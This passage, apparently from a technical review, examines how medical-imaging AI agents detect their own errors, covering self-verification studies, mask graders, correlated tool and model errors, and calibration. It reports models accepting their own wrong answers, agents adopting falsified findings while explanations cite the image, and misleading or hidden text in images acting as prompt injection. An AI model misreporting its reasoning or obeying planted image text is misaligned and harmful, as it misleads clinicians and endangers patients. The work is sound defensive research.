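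Rejecting tool output is useful only when the output is wrong. In the lung PET/CT case, the agent questioned a tool's mask that was nearly correct.

### Finding the step that failed

When a report is wrong, developers need to know which component to repair, and the hospital needs to know which other patients the same fault may have affected. They can seldom identify the fault from the report alone. A tumour measurement that is 4 mm too large could come from a misplaced click, a mask that spills past the tumour's edge, or a measurement taken on the wrong slice.

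A detailed log narrows the search for the cause of an error. MedOpenClaw's log includes each command's settings, the state of the viewer and any file the command creates. In the brain case with the mismatched images, an investigator could see from the log that the software had applied the wrong alignment, whereas the agent's written explanation would have sent them to the wrong images.

However, a log records what each step did but doesn't show which step was wrong. In the lung case, the researchers knew the tumour's reference position, so they could see that the agent had discarded the better mask. A hospital investigating a new patient's result would need an expert to find the tumour first.

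Developers can also replace one step's output with a correct version and see whether the final result improves. The comparison of MedSAM-Agent with a single correct click on lung nodules was such a test.

This method can mislead when two errors cancel out. In the tumour example, masks that were 4 mm too large on both scans gave the correct result, stable disease. If a developer corrected only the first mask, the diameters would become 30 and 37 mm and the result would change to progression. The correction would seem to have caused the error, although the error comes from the second mask, which is still too large. A hospital could cause the same problem by installing a more accurate segmentation tool between a patient's two scans.

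Even a careful classification can leave the source of an error unclear. Lu and colleagues' category for tool output covers both malformed tool responses and a model's misreading of a response. It was GPT-5's most common error type, at 31.9% of its failed cases, but the figure does not show whether the tools or GPT-5 need fixing.

Suppose the guideline-based agent that Buchner and colleagues propose for radiotherapy returns a contour that omits a group of lymph nodes. The same contour could result if the agent retrieved an old guideline, misread the stage of the cancer or left the nodes out of the prompt, or if the segmentation tool ignored part of the prompt.

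A contour that differs from one doctor's reference may reflect a legitimate difference in clinical judgement rather than a mistake. Buchner and colleagues cite national reviews that found marked disagreement between radiotherapy centres over clinical target volumes, although following shared guidelines substantially reduces this disagreement.

Buchner and colleagues also propose three tests of how a segmentation tool responds to language:

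- *Counterfactual prompt testing* changes a detail that matters. If the prompt says "right" instead of "left", the contour should move to the other side.
- *Language ablation* removes the text. If the contour stays the same, the tool was probably not using the text.
- *Semantic invariance testing* rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. The contour should stay the same.

These tests can help distinguish a tool that does not follow its prompt from an agent that writes the wrong prompt, and none requires a reference mask. They would not detect an outdated guideline, because a tool that follows its prompts correctly will also follow a prompt that leaves out the lymph nodes.

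## Whether the model can recognise its own mistakes

A refinement agent corrects a mask only when it finds an error. In clinical use the language model has no reference mask, so it has to judge its own work, which researchers call self-verification. If it approves a wrong mask (a false acceptance), the loop ends and the error passes into the measurement or treatment plan.

The case for self-verification rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Solving *x*³ + *x* = 30 takes some work, but checking that 3 is a solution only requires substituting it into the equation.

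Checking a claim about an image is often no easier than making it. To check the claim that a scan shows fluid around the left lung, a model has to look for the fluid again, as it did when it made the claim. If it misread the scan the first time, it may well repeat the mistake.

### How often models accept wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-verification on questions about medical images, using five public datasets and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model first answered the questions. Then, with no memory of its first attempt, it received the image, the question and its own answer, and had to label the answer correct or incorrect. The models did not receive the reference answers at either stage.

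On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with rates from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Overall, 48.5% of verdicts were wrong. The published averages imply that the models accepted about 81% of their right answers, so a right answer was only slightly more likely to be accepted than a wrong one.

Phi-4-Multimodal, the strictest of the six models, often accepted answers that contradicted each other. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which it had accepted one answer and offered it a different answer to the same question. It accepted both in 187 cases, including 63 of the 68 in which one answer was yes and the other no.

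Each model was also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. All six models judged every wrong answer from all six, without being told which model had written it, giving 122,364 verdicts. After adjusting for some models accepting more answers in general and some errors being more likely to be accepted by any model, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. If a model accepted 60% of another model's errors (odds of 1.5), an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepted 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean 93%.

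Jin and colleagues tested whether models simply prefer their own answers, right or wrong, by using equal numbers of each. On average, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, so general self-preference doesn't fully explain why models accept their own errors. The gap was 26 points for Gemma-4, but MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio for accepting its own errors, favoured its right answers about as much as its wrong ones. General self-preference may explain most of MedGemma's result.

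### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 70% right, and then accepts 71% of its wrong answers and 85% of its right ones. The 85% figure is an assumption, but it matches the average on PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 213 | 87 | 300 |
| Total | 808 | 192 | 1,000 |

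The model accepted 808 answers, of which 595 (74%) were right. Without any check, 70% of answers were right, so the model's approval adds very little. More than half of the answers it rejected were also right, so an agent that revised every rejected answer would revise more right answers than wrong ones, putting the right ones at risk.

The value of an acceptance depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates:

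odds after acceptance = odds before × (true acceptance ÷ false acceptance)

When the model accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right rise from 2.33 to 2.33 × (0.85 ÷ 0.71) = 2.79, which raises the probability from about 70% to 74%. If the model accepted only 10% of its wrong answers instead of 71%, the probability would be 95%. A developer who reports only how often an agent approves its own work has not shown that the approved answers are more likely to be right.

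### Why a second look repeats the error

One possible explanation is that seeing the proposed answer sways the model. To test this, Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answers and had the models answer the same questions again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Only 8.3% of the new answers were correct when scored against the references.

Another possibility is that the models rely too little on the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one available, the models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 80% of the right ones. Changing the image therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. This does not prove that the models ignored the image, because the substitute may sometimes have shown the same finding.

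The relevant region was also marked on scans where an expert had already drawn a box around it. Acceptance fell by 7.6 percentage points for wrong answers and 6.4 points for right ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This result is relevant to refinement agents because a coloured overlay also directs the model to a region without showing whether it is the right one.

The models did better when they were given a fact that settled the question. In one test, they had to judge statements about whether a box lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were correct in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 57% when given the coordinate they needed, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. The improvement supports the idea that a check needs specific evidence. However, 57% is poor when the text contains the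 answer, and it suggests that these small models have trouble using evidence as well as finding it.

Jin and colleagues built a more specific check, MirageCheck, from these results. It applies to answers that the model has already accepted, and begins by having the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. Three stages follow:

1. *Contrast.* The model receives the two answers without the image and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. If one answer places the fluid on the left and the other on the right, the question could be which side the fluid is on.
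2. *Measure.* In a fresh session, the model receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It records what it sees.
3. *Bind.* The model receives this record and both answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the record supports. The original acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer.

Averaged across models, MirageCheck had a false acceptance rate of 44.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer. The paper's results for each dataset give a larger reduction, from 58.9% to 39.5%, and the paper does not explain why the two sets of results differ.

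The check also rejects more right answers. Judging by the averages for each model, it accepts about 64% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. In the example of 1,000 answers, it would accept 585, 77% of them right, and would reject about 250 of the 700 right answers. It needs about nine model requests per answer.

Greater strictness doesn't explain all of MirageCheck's gain. On PMC-VQA, MirageCheck's verdicts were better than the plain check's, whereas rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random made the verdicts slightly worse. But on MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was 51.8%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a coin toss would score 50%.

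### When the verdict guides the next attempt

In a loop, a false acceptance can carry an error into later turns. Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop in which the model answered, judged its answer, and received the verdict and explanation before answering again. Of the answers that were wrong at the start, 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong, and accepted, at the end, depending on the dataset, and the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

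Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop made more answers wrong than it corrected. The instructions may have contributed, because the published prompt for the next attempt includes a request for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict was. This could lead a model to change an answer it had rightly approved.

When MirageCheck replaced the plain check, accuracy after five turns was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. The share of initially wrong answers that were falsely accepted at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. The better check prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but the loop still did not meaningfully raise accuracy. It also failed to help MedGemma, whose false acceptances became more common on three of the five datasets.

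Sayeedi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Route, Retrieve, Reflect, Repair*, report a more successful loop, called R4. It writes reports on chest X-rays and draws boxes around abnormalities. The system works as follows:

1. A *Router* chooses instructions suited to the patient's history and the type of examination.
2. A *Retriever* finds similar past cases and uses them as examples to produce three draft reports with boxes.
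3. A *Reflector* lists the problems in each draft. It looks for mishandled negation, confusion of left and right, unsupported claims, contradictions and missing findings. The draft with the fewest and least serious problems goes forward.
4. A *Repairer* revises the report and boxes. The last two steps repeat until the Reflector finds no significant problem or the system reaches a limit.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, the average report score rose from 5.58 to 8.02 out of 10. GPT-4o-mini scored each report by comparing it with a radiologist's. The score for the boxes, which rewards finding abnormalities and penalises false detections, rose from 7.5 to 11.0 out of 100. A detector trained on annotated X-rays scored 29.8.

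These gains are weak evidence that the model can recognise its mistakes, because the full system also adds tailored instructions, past examples and extra drafts to the cycle of criticism and repair, and Sayeedi and colleagues do not test it without the Reflector. They also do not measure how often the Reflector finds no problem in a wrong report. An independent critic with a specific list of errors may do better than a model that only labels its own answer correct or incorrect, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

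R4 also stores its finished reports as examples for future cases, and the published procedure does not require an expert to approve them first. If the Reflector misses an error, the report containing it could influence later patients' reports.

### Checking that the target is there

Before judging an outline, a checker should establish that the scan contains the structure. *MedVeriSeg* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that, like LISA, produce masks with a special token. Its benchmark has 3,014 requests for structures that are present and 3,008 for structures that are absent. Two medical models, MediSee and MedPLIB, returned a mask for every request, including those for absent structures.

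Tong and colleagues added a check that needs no further training. It compares the internal vector for the mask token with the features of each part of the image to map where the model is responding. Three scores describe this map: how strongly the peak stands out, how tightly the high values cluster, and how much of the response lies in one connected region. The system treats the target as present if all three scores are high and absent if all three are low. When they disagree, a multimodal model examines the scan and the map separately, and a formula combines its judgements with the scores.

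With this check, MediSee rejected 77.9% of false requests and accepted 90.0% of valid ones. The internal scores contributed much of the combined system's performance, but when used alone in a small trial, they gave the correct result for only 57 of 101 samples.

Failing to reject 22% of false requests would be a serious problem in screening, producing about 210 false masks among the 950 tumour-free people in the earlier example. The rate on healthy patients could be higher, because a request for a liver tumour on a scan of a healthy liver is probably harder to reject than a request for a kidney on a brain scan. The procedure that generated the false requests favoured structures from distant parts of the body and left out those likely to appear in the same region, although clinicians later replaced some of the obvious cases with harder ones.

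Tong and colleagues showed multimodal models a scan and asked whether a structure was present. The models were biased towards answering no, whereas those in Verification Mirage were biased towards acceptance. LLaVA-Med, a biomedical model, recognised the part of a brain tumour that brightens with contrast dye in only 4% of cases where it was present, but correctly answered no in 97% of cases where it was absent. For Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, the figures were 44% and 92%. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so it is unclear why the biases differed. A developer who changes the wording of a check would need to measure both false acceptances and false rejections again.

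### Language models as graders of masks

The 71% figure may not apply to masks, because Verification Mirage tested written answers. A mask is more concrete than a written answer. If its outline crosses a sharp edge into a neighbouring organ, or it has a hole in the middle, the overlay may show the error without the model having to segment the organ again. Checking for such errors could well be easier than producing the mask.

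To reject a neat outline around the wrong structure, the model has to know where the right structure is, and it already got that wrong when it placed the prompt. Self-verification may therefore work better on ragged edges than on misplaced masks, even though misplaced masks can do more harm.

*Beyond Pixel Agreement* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of mask grading. Its dataset contains 479 CT, MRI and PET/CT images with masks from nnU-Net, a widely used task-specific network. Clinical experts rated each mask's usability from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counted as acceptable. Four language models then graded 96 of the masks. The prompt had them recall the organ's normal appearance, examine the outline, judge whether it was anatomically plausible and give an overall score.

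The precision and recall that Sheng and colleagues report imply these counts:

| Model | Acceptable masks accepted | Unacceptable masks accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 58 (86%) | 13 of 38 (34%) | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 34 of 58 (59%) | 5 of 38 (13%) | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 46 of 58 (79%) | 18 of 38 (47%) | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 of 58 (38%) | 1 of 38 (3%) | 61% |

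All four false-acceptance rates are well below 71%. If 70% of masks were acceptable, as in the earlier example, 85% of those that Gemini accepted would be acceptable, compared with 74% for the plain check on written answers. Larger models and a more structured prompt may both have helped. But Gemini still approved about a third of the 38 masks that experts had rejected. With so few masks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 50%.

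The stricter models would cause a different problem in a refinement loop. Llama 4 Maverick approved only one bad mask, but it rejected 36 of the 58 good ones. An agent with this grader would keep correcting masks that were already acceptable, and further corrections can make a mask worse. Maverick's accuracy was 61%, about what a grader would achieve by accepting every mask.

The graders in this test had no part in making the masks. In a refinement agent, the language model that inspects the mask also chose the clicks or the phrase that produced it, so the leniency that Jin and colleagues found towards a model's own errors could lead it to accept more bad masks. Neither study measured this. A suitable test would have an agent judge its own finished masks, and would report separately how many good and bad ones it accepted. Agents trained to stop on a finished mask need the same test. IR-SIS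 does not rely on the language model's judgement of the mask, but its formula passes masks that are too large.

The effect of using a stronger model is also unclear. The six models in Verification Mirage are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters each, and the four graders date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may recognise more errors, but they may also make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving a higher share of subtle ones for the check to find. A developer therefore cannot assume that false acceptance falls as accuracy rises.

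Some researchers already use language models' grades as evidence that a segmentation system works. *Large Language Model Evaluated Stand-alone Attention-Assisted Graph Neural Network* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate polyp masks on five criteria, including clinical usefulness. In *Autoadaptive Medical Segment Anything Model* (2025), language models graded masks of thigh muscles, but the researchers withheld the scans for privacy. Without the scans, a model can judge whether a mask is shaped like a muscle, but not whether it covers the patient's muscle.

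### Graders trained on bad masks

A developer can also train a separate model to grade masks. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, did this for 142 structures on CT scans. They saved a segmentation network at ten points during training, so that its masks ranged from very poor to good, and calculated each mask's Dice score against a reference. This gave them about 4 million examples without anyone grading masks by hand. Their grader, SegAE, takes a CT slice, a mask and the name of the structure, and predicts the mask's Dice score.

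SegAE's predictions had a correlation of 0.902 with the true scores on scans held back from training. On a different CT dataset, the correlation was 0.850 for masks the researchers had shrunk and 0.775 for masks they had expanded. SegAE takes 0.06 seconds to grade a 3D mask, so an agent could use it in every refinement round with almost no delay.

Predicted scores can correlate highly with true scores and still be far off for individual masks. With a correlation of 0.902, the typical prediction error is about √(1 − 0.902²), or 0.43, times the standard deviation of the true scores. If that standard deviation were 0.25, the typical error would be about 0.11, enough to confuse a Dice of 0.75 with one of 0.86. The test also included many very poor masks, which are easy to tell from good ones. In a hospital where most masks are fairly good, the correlation would probably be lower. Chen, Zhou and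 colleagues do not report how many bad masks would pass at a given threshold.

An agent also can't tell from a single predicted score where to place its next click. *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy* (Dronne, Clark and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that learn what normal head-and-neck contours look like and flag departures from them. Both detected some of the simulated errors. The model that reconstructed the expected contour from the scan located subtle boundary errors more consistently. An agent could use these locations to choose corrections, as MISeg-Agent does with its own error estimates.

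Even a perfect prediction of Dice would have the same weaknesses as Dice itself. For example, SegAE could correctly predict a Dice score of 0.98 for a tumour mask that wrongly covers a small part of the spinal cord. *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning* notes that clinics still rely heavily on physicians and dosimetrists (who plan the radiation dose) to check automatic contours, because a contour can fit well geometrically and still be clinically unacceptable.

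## Whether agreement between tool and model is evidence

If a language model is poor at detecting its own errors, another component might catch them. An agent could accept a result when the tool and the model agree and send the case to a doctor when they don't. How strongly their agreement supports the result depends on whether they make mistakes on the same patients.

Suppose a tool and a language model each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lesion is cancerous, and each is right for 80% of patients. Their errors could overlap in different ways:

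| Errors | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94% |
| Partly shared | 70% | 20% | 10% | 88% |
| Always on the same patients | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Suppose the tool and the model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of patients. If their errors are independent, agreement raises the probability of a right answer to 94%. If they always err on the same patients, they never disagree, and the probability stays at 80%. A hospital that knows only the accuracy of each component cannot tell which case applies.

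### Why errors coincide

Components that read the same image are all exposed to its defects, and a defect that misleads several of them at once is a shared fault.

Components can also influence each other. If the language model clicks in the wrong place, the tool's mask tends to match the mistake, as it did in the lung PET/CT case with VISTA3D.

The model may also abandon a correct answer after reading a tool's output. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 non-medical cases in which the tool was wrong and the model had been right before calling it. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (14%). The figure is rough because another language model labelled the tool outputs, and two runs of the labelling differed on 35% of the cases.

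The agent's explanation may not reveal such a switch. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot audit, agents assessed an image and then received a false claim about it. Almost none of the agents that adopted the claim mentioned that it conflicted with their earlier assessment. In every group of cases, at least two-thirds of the explanations cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. Someone reading only the final explanation could mistake the agent's agreement for independent confirmation.

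A second language model used as the checker may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one public leaderboard and 42% on another. The overlap was greater for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

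Agreement can still be informative. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on 169 written radiology questions, with and without a shared report of relevant medical facts. With the report, a median of 97% of models chose the most popular answer when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, so a nearly unanimous answer was usually right.

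The shared report strengthened the models' agreement on a correct majority answer for 95 questions, but also on a wrong one for 11. The average share of models answering correctly rose from 74% to 81%, but the majority was right on 149 questions, down from 153.

### A ceiling on what disagreement can detect

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, classify the joint results of a tool and a language model as follows:

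- *Both right.*
- *Tool wrong.* The model is right, so they disagree.
- *Model wrong.* The tool is right, so they disagree.
- *Both wrong and agreeing.*

The tool and the model can also both be wrong and disagree, but only if there are more than two possible answers. In a yes-or-no diagnosis where the right answer is "cancer", the only wrong answer is "not cancer", so if both are wrong, they must agree.

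A check that compares the two answers therefore detects every case in which exactly one component is wrong and none in which both are. Let *t* be the share of all cases in which only the tool is wrong, *m* the share in which only the model is wrong, and *b* the share in which both are wrong. The highest share of faulty cases that the comparison can detect is:

Detection ceiling = (*t* + *m*) ÷ (*t* + *m* + *b*)

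In the earlier example, the ceiling is 0.89 (32 ÷ 36) if the errors are independent, 0.67 (20 ÷ 30) if they are partly shared, and 0 if they always coincide.

*Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) trains a chest X-ray agent to choose which tool to trust for each type of question when the tools' outputs conflict. This could help the agent find the right answer when one tool is wrong, but not when all the tools make the same mistake, because their outputs then agree.

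### A dermatology agent with misleading text in its images

Paul and colleagues measured the ceiling on an agent that classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancer or non-cancer. The agent works as follows:

1. SAM outlines the lesion, and software crops the photograph around it.
2. BiomedCLIP, a network that places similar images close together in a space of vectors, retrieves the five most similar photographs from a reference pool of 1,609.
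3. The majority diagnosis among those five becomes the tool's answer.
4. A language model examines the photograph, takes the retrieved cases into account and gives the final answer.

They tested two small language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B, on 344 images from 206 patients. They also compared this order of steps with one in which BiomedCLIP searches using the full photograph instead of the crop. To create a shared fault, they added text contradicting the correct diagnosis to each image.

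The published proportions imply roughly these results for every 100 altered images, averaged over the two language models:

| | Crop first | Full image |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 23 | 19 |
| Exactly one wrong | 22 | 46 |
| Both wrong and agreeing | 55 | 35 |
| Detection ceiling | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The order matters because BiomedCLIP works on a small version of each image it receives. Shrinking the full photograph made the text too small for it to read reliably, but text in the crop stayed legible. With full-image retrieval, the tool was more often right when the language model was wrong, so comparing their answers could reveal the error.

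The two designs had similar balanced accuracy. On altered images, it was 0.247 with cropping first and 0.270 with full-image retrieval. On clean images, it was 0.772 and 0.766, respectively. A developer choosing by accuracy on clean images would slightly favour cropping first, even though its detection ceiling is half that of full-image retrieval.

Even the higher ceiling overstates how many wrong final diagnoses the comparison can catch, because it includes cases in which the tool was wrong but the final diagnosis was right. With full-image retrieval, the language model was wrong on about 73 of every 100 altered images, and the tool disagreed with it on 38 of those. The comparison could therefore catch about 52% of the wrong final diagnoses.

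Some of the agreement came from the language model relying on the retrieved cases. When Paul and colleagues withheld those cases from the model, the share of images on which the tool and the model were both wrong fell from 55% to 38% with cropping before retrieval, and from 35% to 28% with full-image retrieval. The remaining joint errors are consistent with the text misleading the tool and the model separately.

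The masks hardly changed. In a sample of 100 images, SAM's masks from before and after the alteration overlapped with a mean IoU of 0.94, and two reviewers found that the masks covered the visible lesion in 93% of cases. Someone inspecting the outlines would have had little warning that the diagnoses were wrong.

The order also mattered in 309 photographs from a hospital in Argentina, where both components were wrong on 49% of altered images with cropping first and 31% with full-image retrieval. How often both fail depends on the alteration, however, and in another version of the test both were wrong on at most 9% of images in either order.

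All of these images are clinical photographs, and both language models have about 7 billion parameters. The proportions could be quite different for CT or MRI, or for larger models. The agent also makes a diagnosis instead of refining a mask over several rounds. The ceiling formula applies to any pair of yes-or-no answers, but developers would have to measure the proportions for their own system.

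### Stable answers and unchanged confidence

A system might also try to detect errors by asking the same question several times. Paul and colleagues asked for each diagnosis five times and counted an answer as stable if at least four attempts agreed. They compared the agent with the same language models working without tools:

| | No tools | Full image | Crop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, clean images | 0.741 | 0.766 | 0.772 |
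| Balanced accuracy, misleading text | 0.384 | 0.270 | 0.247 |
| Balanced accuracy, blur or compression | 0.662 | 0.679 | 0.681 |
| Stable wrong answers, clean images | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Stable wrong answers, misleading text | 29% | 38% | 44% |
| Stable wrong answers, blur or compression | 18% | 19% | 19% |

The tools made the system slightly more accurate on clean images but more vulnerable to misleading text. Without tools, the text raised the rate of stable wrong answers by 23 percentage points. With cropping first, it raised the rate by 39 points, 1.70 times as much (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.13). With full-image retrieval, the increase was 1.43 times as large as without tools.

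Blur and compression showed no detectable amplification. The ratio was 1.17 for both designs, but the confidence intervals ran from 0.88 to about 1.5, so they do not rule out a moderate effect. The ratio also compares only growth in total errors. It does not show whether the tool and the language model failed on the same blurred images, which determines how strong their agreement is as evidence.

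The language models' stated confidence did not indicate these errors either. With misleading text and cropping first, it averaged 0.86, although only about a quarter of the answers were right. Paul and colleagues also calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. It rose from 0.098 on clean images to 0.612 on altered ones, compared with a rise from 0.094 to 0.428 without tools.

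Larger models can fail in a similar way. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 benign moles. The models were right in 58% to 62% of attempts on clean images and in less than 2% when text contradicted the diagnosis, but their average stated confidence did not fall.

Repeating the question made the models' wrong answers look more reliable. Over three attempts, the models changed their diagnosis at least once for 15% to 25% of cases with clean images, but for at most 2% with images altered by misleading text. An agent that used consistency to judge reliability would therefore have rated the answers on the altered images as the most reliable.

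Güler and colleagues chose the text to contradict every correct diagnosis, so the experiment measures a worst case rather than how often such errors occur in practice. It also tested language models without separate tools, so it does not set an upper limit on how much larger models can detect.

### Text that is already on medical images

Text can influence a system even when nobody is attacking it. Pathologists often write on the glass slides that hold tissue samples, for example to record a case number, the size of a tumour or how many lymph nodes contain cancer. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *A pen mark is all you need*, found pen marks on an average of 11.6% of slides across nine collections in a large public archive. In a survey of five German pathology institutes, 18.1% of slides had marks and two-thirds of those had readable text, so about 12% of all slides had writing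 that a model might read.

Clusmann and colleagues then added correct or false labels to slide images and tested three models from 2024. With false labels, none of the models gave a correct answer on three diagnostic tasks, whereas accuracy with correct labels was 84% to 100%. Asking the models to focus on the tissue and ignore the labels did not significantly improve accuracy.

Most handwritten labels in a real archive are probably correct, though the survey did not measure how many were wrong. Even correct labels can make a model appear able to diagnose tissue when it is repeating a pathologist's conclusion. If a tool and a language model both read the same label, their agreement provides no new evidence about the tissue.

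Medical training may not solve this. *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a statement from EKFZ for Digital Health, one of the research centres behind the slide study, suggests that models trained specifically for pathology would presumably be less susceptible, but the study did not include any. In the dermatology experiment, when cropping came first, the medically trained LLaVA-Med had more stable wrong answers than the general-purpose Qwen (48% compared with 40%). The two models also differed in how well they used tools, so the difference doesn't show that medical training made the problem worse.

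Misleading text in radiology images can also deceive models. *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 600 brain MRI studies. When the misleading text was visible, every model reported a tumour on every tumour-free scan. Text that people could not see lowered median accuracy from 0.69 to 0.43, and protective instructions raised it only to 0.56. A human reviewer might have no reason to suspect an image with hidden text.

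A second copy of the language model is also exposed to the text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) demonstrated this vulnerability on several types of medical image. Paul and colleagues note that having a second copy supervise the first did not fix the problem for three of the four models tested in that study.

### Making the checks more independent

One way to reduce the damage is to look for the fault directly. Paul and colleagues ran a text detector on the full-resolution photographs. It flagged 83% of the altered images, including 87% of those on which both components were wrong when cropping came first. It also flagged about 5% of clean images. The detector uses the same photograph as the other components, but it responds to the text that causes their errors. It would not detect a shared fault of another kind, such as distortion from a metal implant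 in a CT scan.

False alarms could also outnumber correct ones. If 1% of 10,000 images contained misleading text, the detector would flag 83 of those 100 images and wrongly flag about 495 of the other 9,900. Flagging would be even less practical for pathology slides, where writing is common and usually harmless. Clusmann and colleagues suggest covering labels or removing the background before giving the image to a model.

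Paul and colleagues tested a more general check, with mixed results. It combined the comparison of answers with simple measurements of image quality and text-like patterns. When the check flagged a case, the system queried the language model again without the retrieved cases and withheld the diagnosis if the new answer was unstable. When the system answered 82% of cases, 16% of its answers were stable but wrong with full-image retrieval, compared with 39% when it cropped the image first. The check flagged only 11% of cases in which both components were wrong, so the system did not query the model again for most of them.

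Finer diagnostic labels would allow two wrong components to disagree. If the correct diagnosis is melanoma, one might answer "benign mole" and the other "seborrhoeic keratosis", a harmless growth. A yes-or-no comparison would count both as "not cancer", but comparing the specific diagnoses would show the disagreement. Paul and colleagues did not test this, although their datasets contain six diagnoses. Finer labels could help little if the fault leads both components to the same wrong diagnosis.

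Evidence from outside the image could help when every reading of the image is unreliable. Paul and colleagues propose using records of where an image came from, a separate estimate of the likely diagnosis, or an earlier human review, but they have not tested these either. Such evidence has to be independent of the fault. Güler and colleagues found that misleading text in the image file's metadata reduced accuracy to almost zero, as did text in the picture. A biopsy result would be a stronger check, because altering the photograph does not change the tissue.

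An agent could compare its mask with one from a task-specific network that finds the organ without a prompt. A misplaced click would not affect that network, so close overlap with its mask would be better evidence than close overlap with a second mask made from the same click. Both masks could still follow the same misleading edge on the scan. Developers could measure this risk on scans with reference masks by counting how often the two masks closely match when both are wrong.

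## Overconfidence and when a system should defer

A hospital could still use an agent that misses many of its own errors by accepting only the confident results and passing the rest to a doctor, which researchers call deferral. For this to work, the system needs a confidence signal that is lower for wrong results than for right ones.

### Four confidence signals

A refinement agent has four possible signals, which measure different things:

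| Signal | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | The segmentation tool's estimate of how good a whole mask is | Does not show which part is wrong |
| Pixel-level uncertainty | How unsure the tool is about each pixel | Often low inside a large, confident mistake |
| Stated confidence | The certainty that the language model writes in its answer | Often high for wrong answers |
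| Stability | How often the language model repeats its answer when asked again | A wrong answer can be stable |

Tools in the SAM family can return several masks for one prompt. *BALD-SAM* (2026) describes the usual rule of keeping the mask with the highest quality score. This score can help choose among candidates even if it is not the probability that the chosen mask is right. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) reports that the tools' uncertainty stops tracking their errors on images unlike their training images.

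Pixel-level uncertainty often comes from entropy. If *p* is the probability the tool gives that a pixel belongs to the target, then:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and close to 0 when *p* is near 0 or 1. If a tool misses a tumour and gives each tumour pixel a probability of 0.01, the entropy of each pixel is only 0.08, so the map shows almost no uncertainty there.

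Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, measured this weakness on skin photographs and breast ultrasound. They flagged the 10% of each image with the highest entropy. The flagged areas contained only 21% of the wrong pixels that lay away from the mask's outline in the skin photographs and 15% in the ultrasound images. A separate network trained to predict errors raised these figures to 53% and 43%.

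Other methods segment the image repeatedly and measure how much each pixel's result varies. Test-time augmentation flips or rotates the image each time, while Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network. Neither reliably finds a mistake that the tool makes every time.

### Calibration is not enough

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The formula for expected calibration error (ECE), with answers grouped by confidence, is:

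ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − mean confidence|)

Suppose a language model judges 100 masks. It states 95% confidence in 80 of its judgements and gets 60 of them (75%) right. It states 60% confidence in the other 20 and gets 10 of them (50%) right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18.

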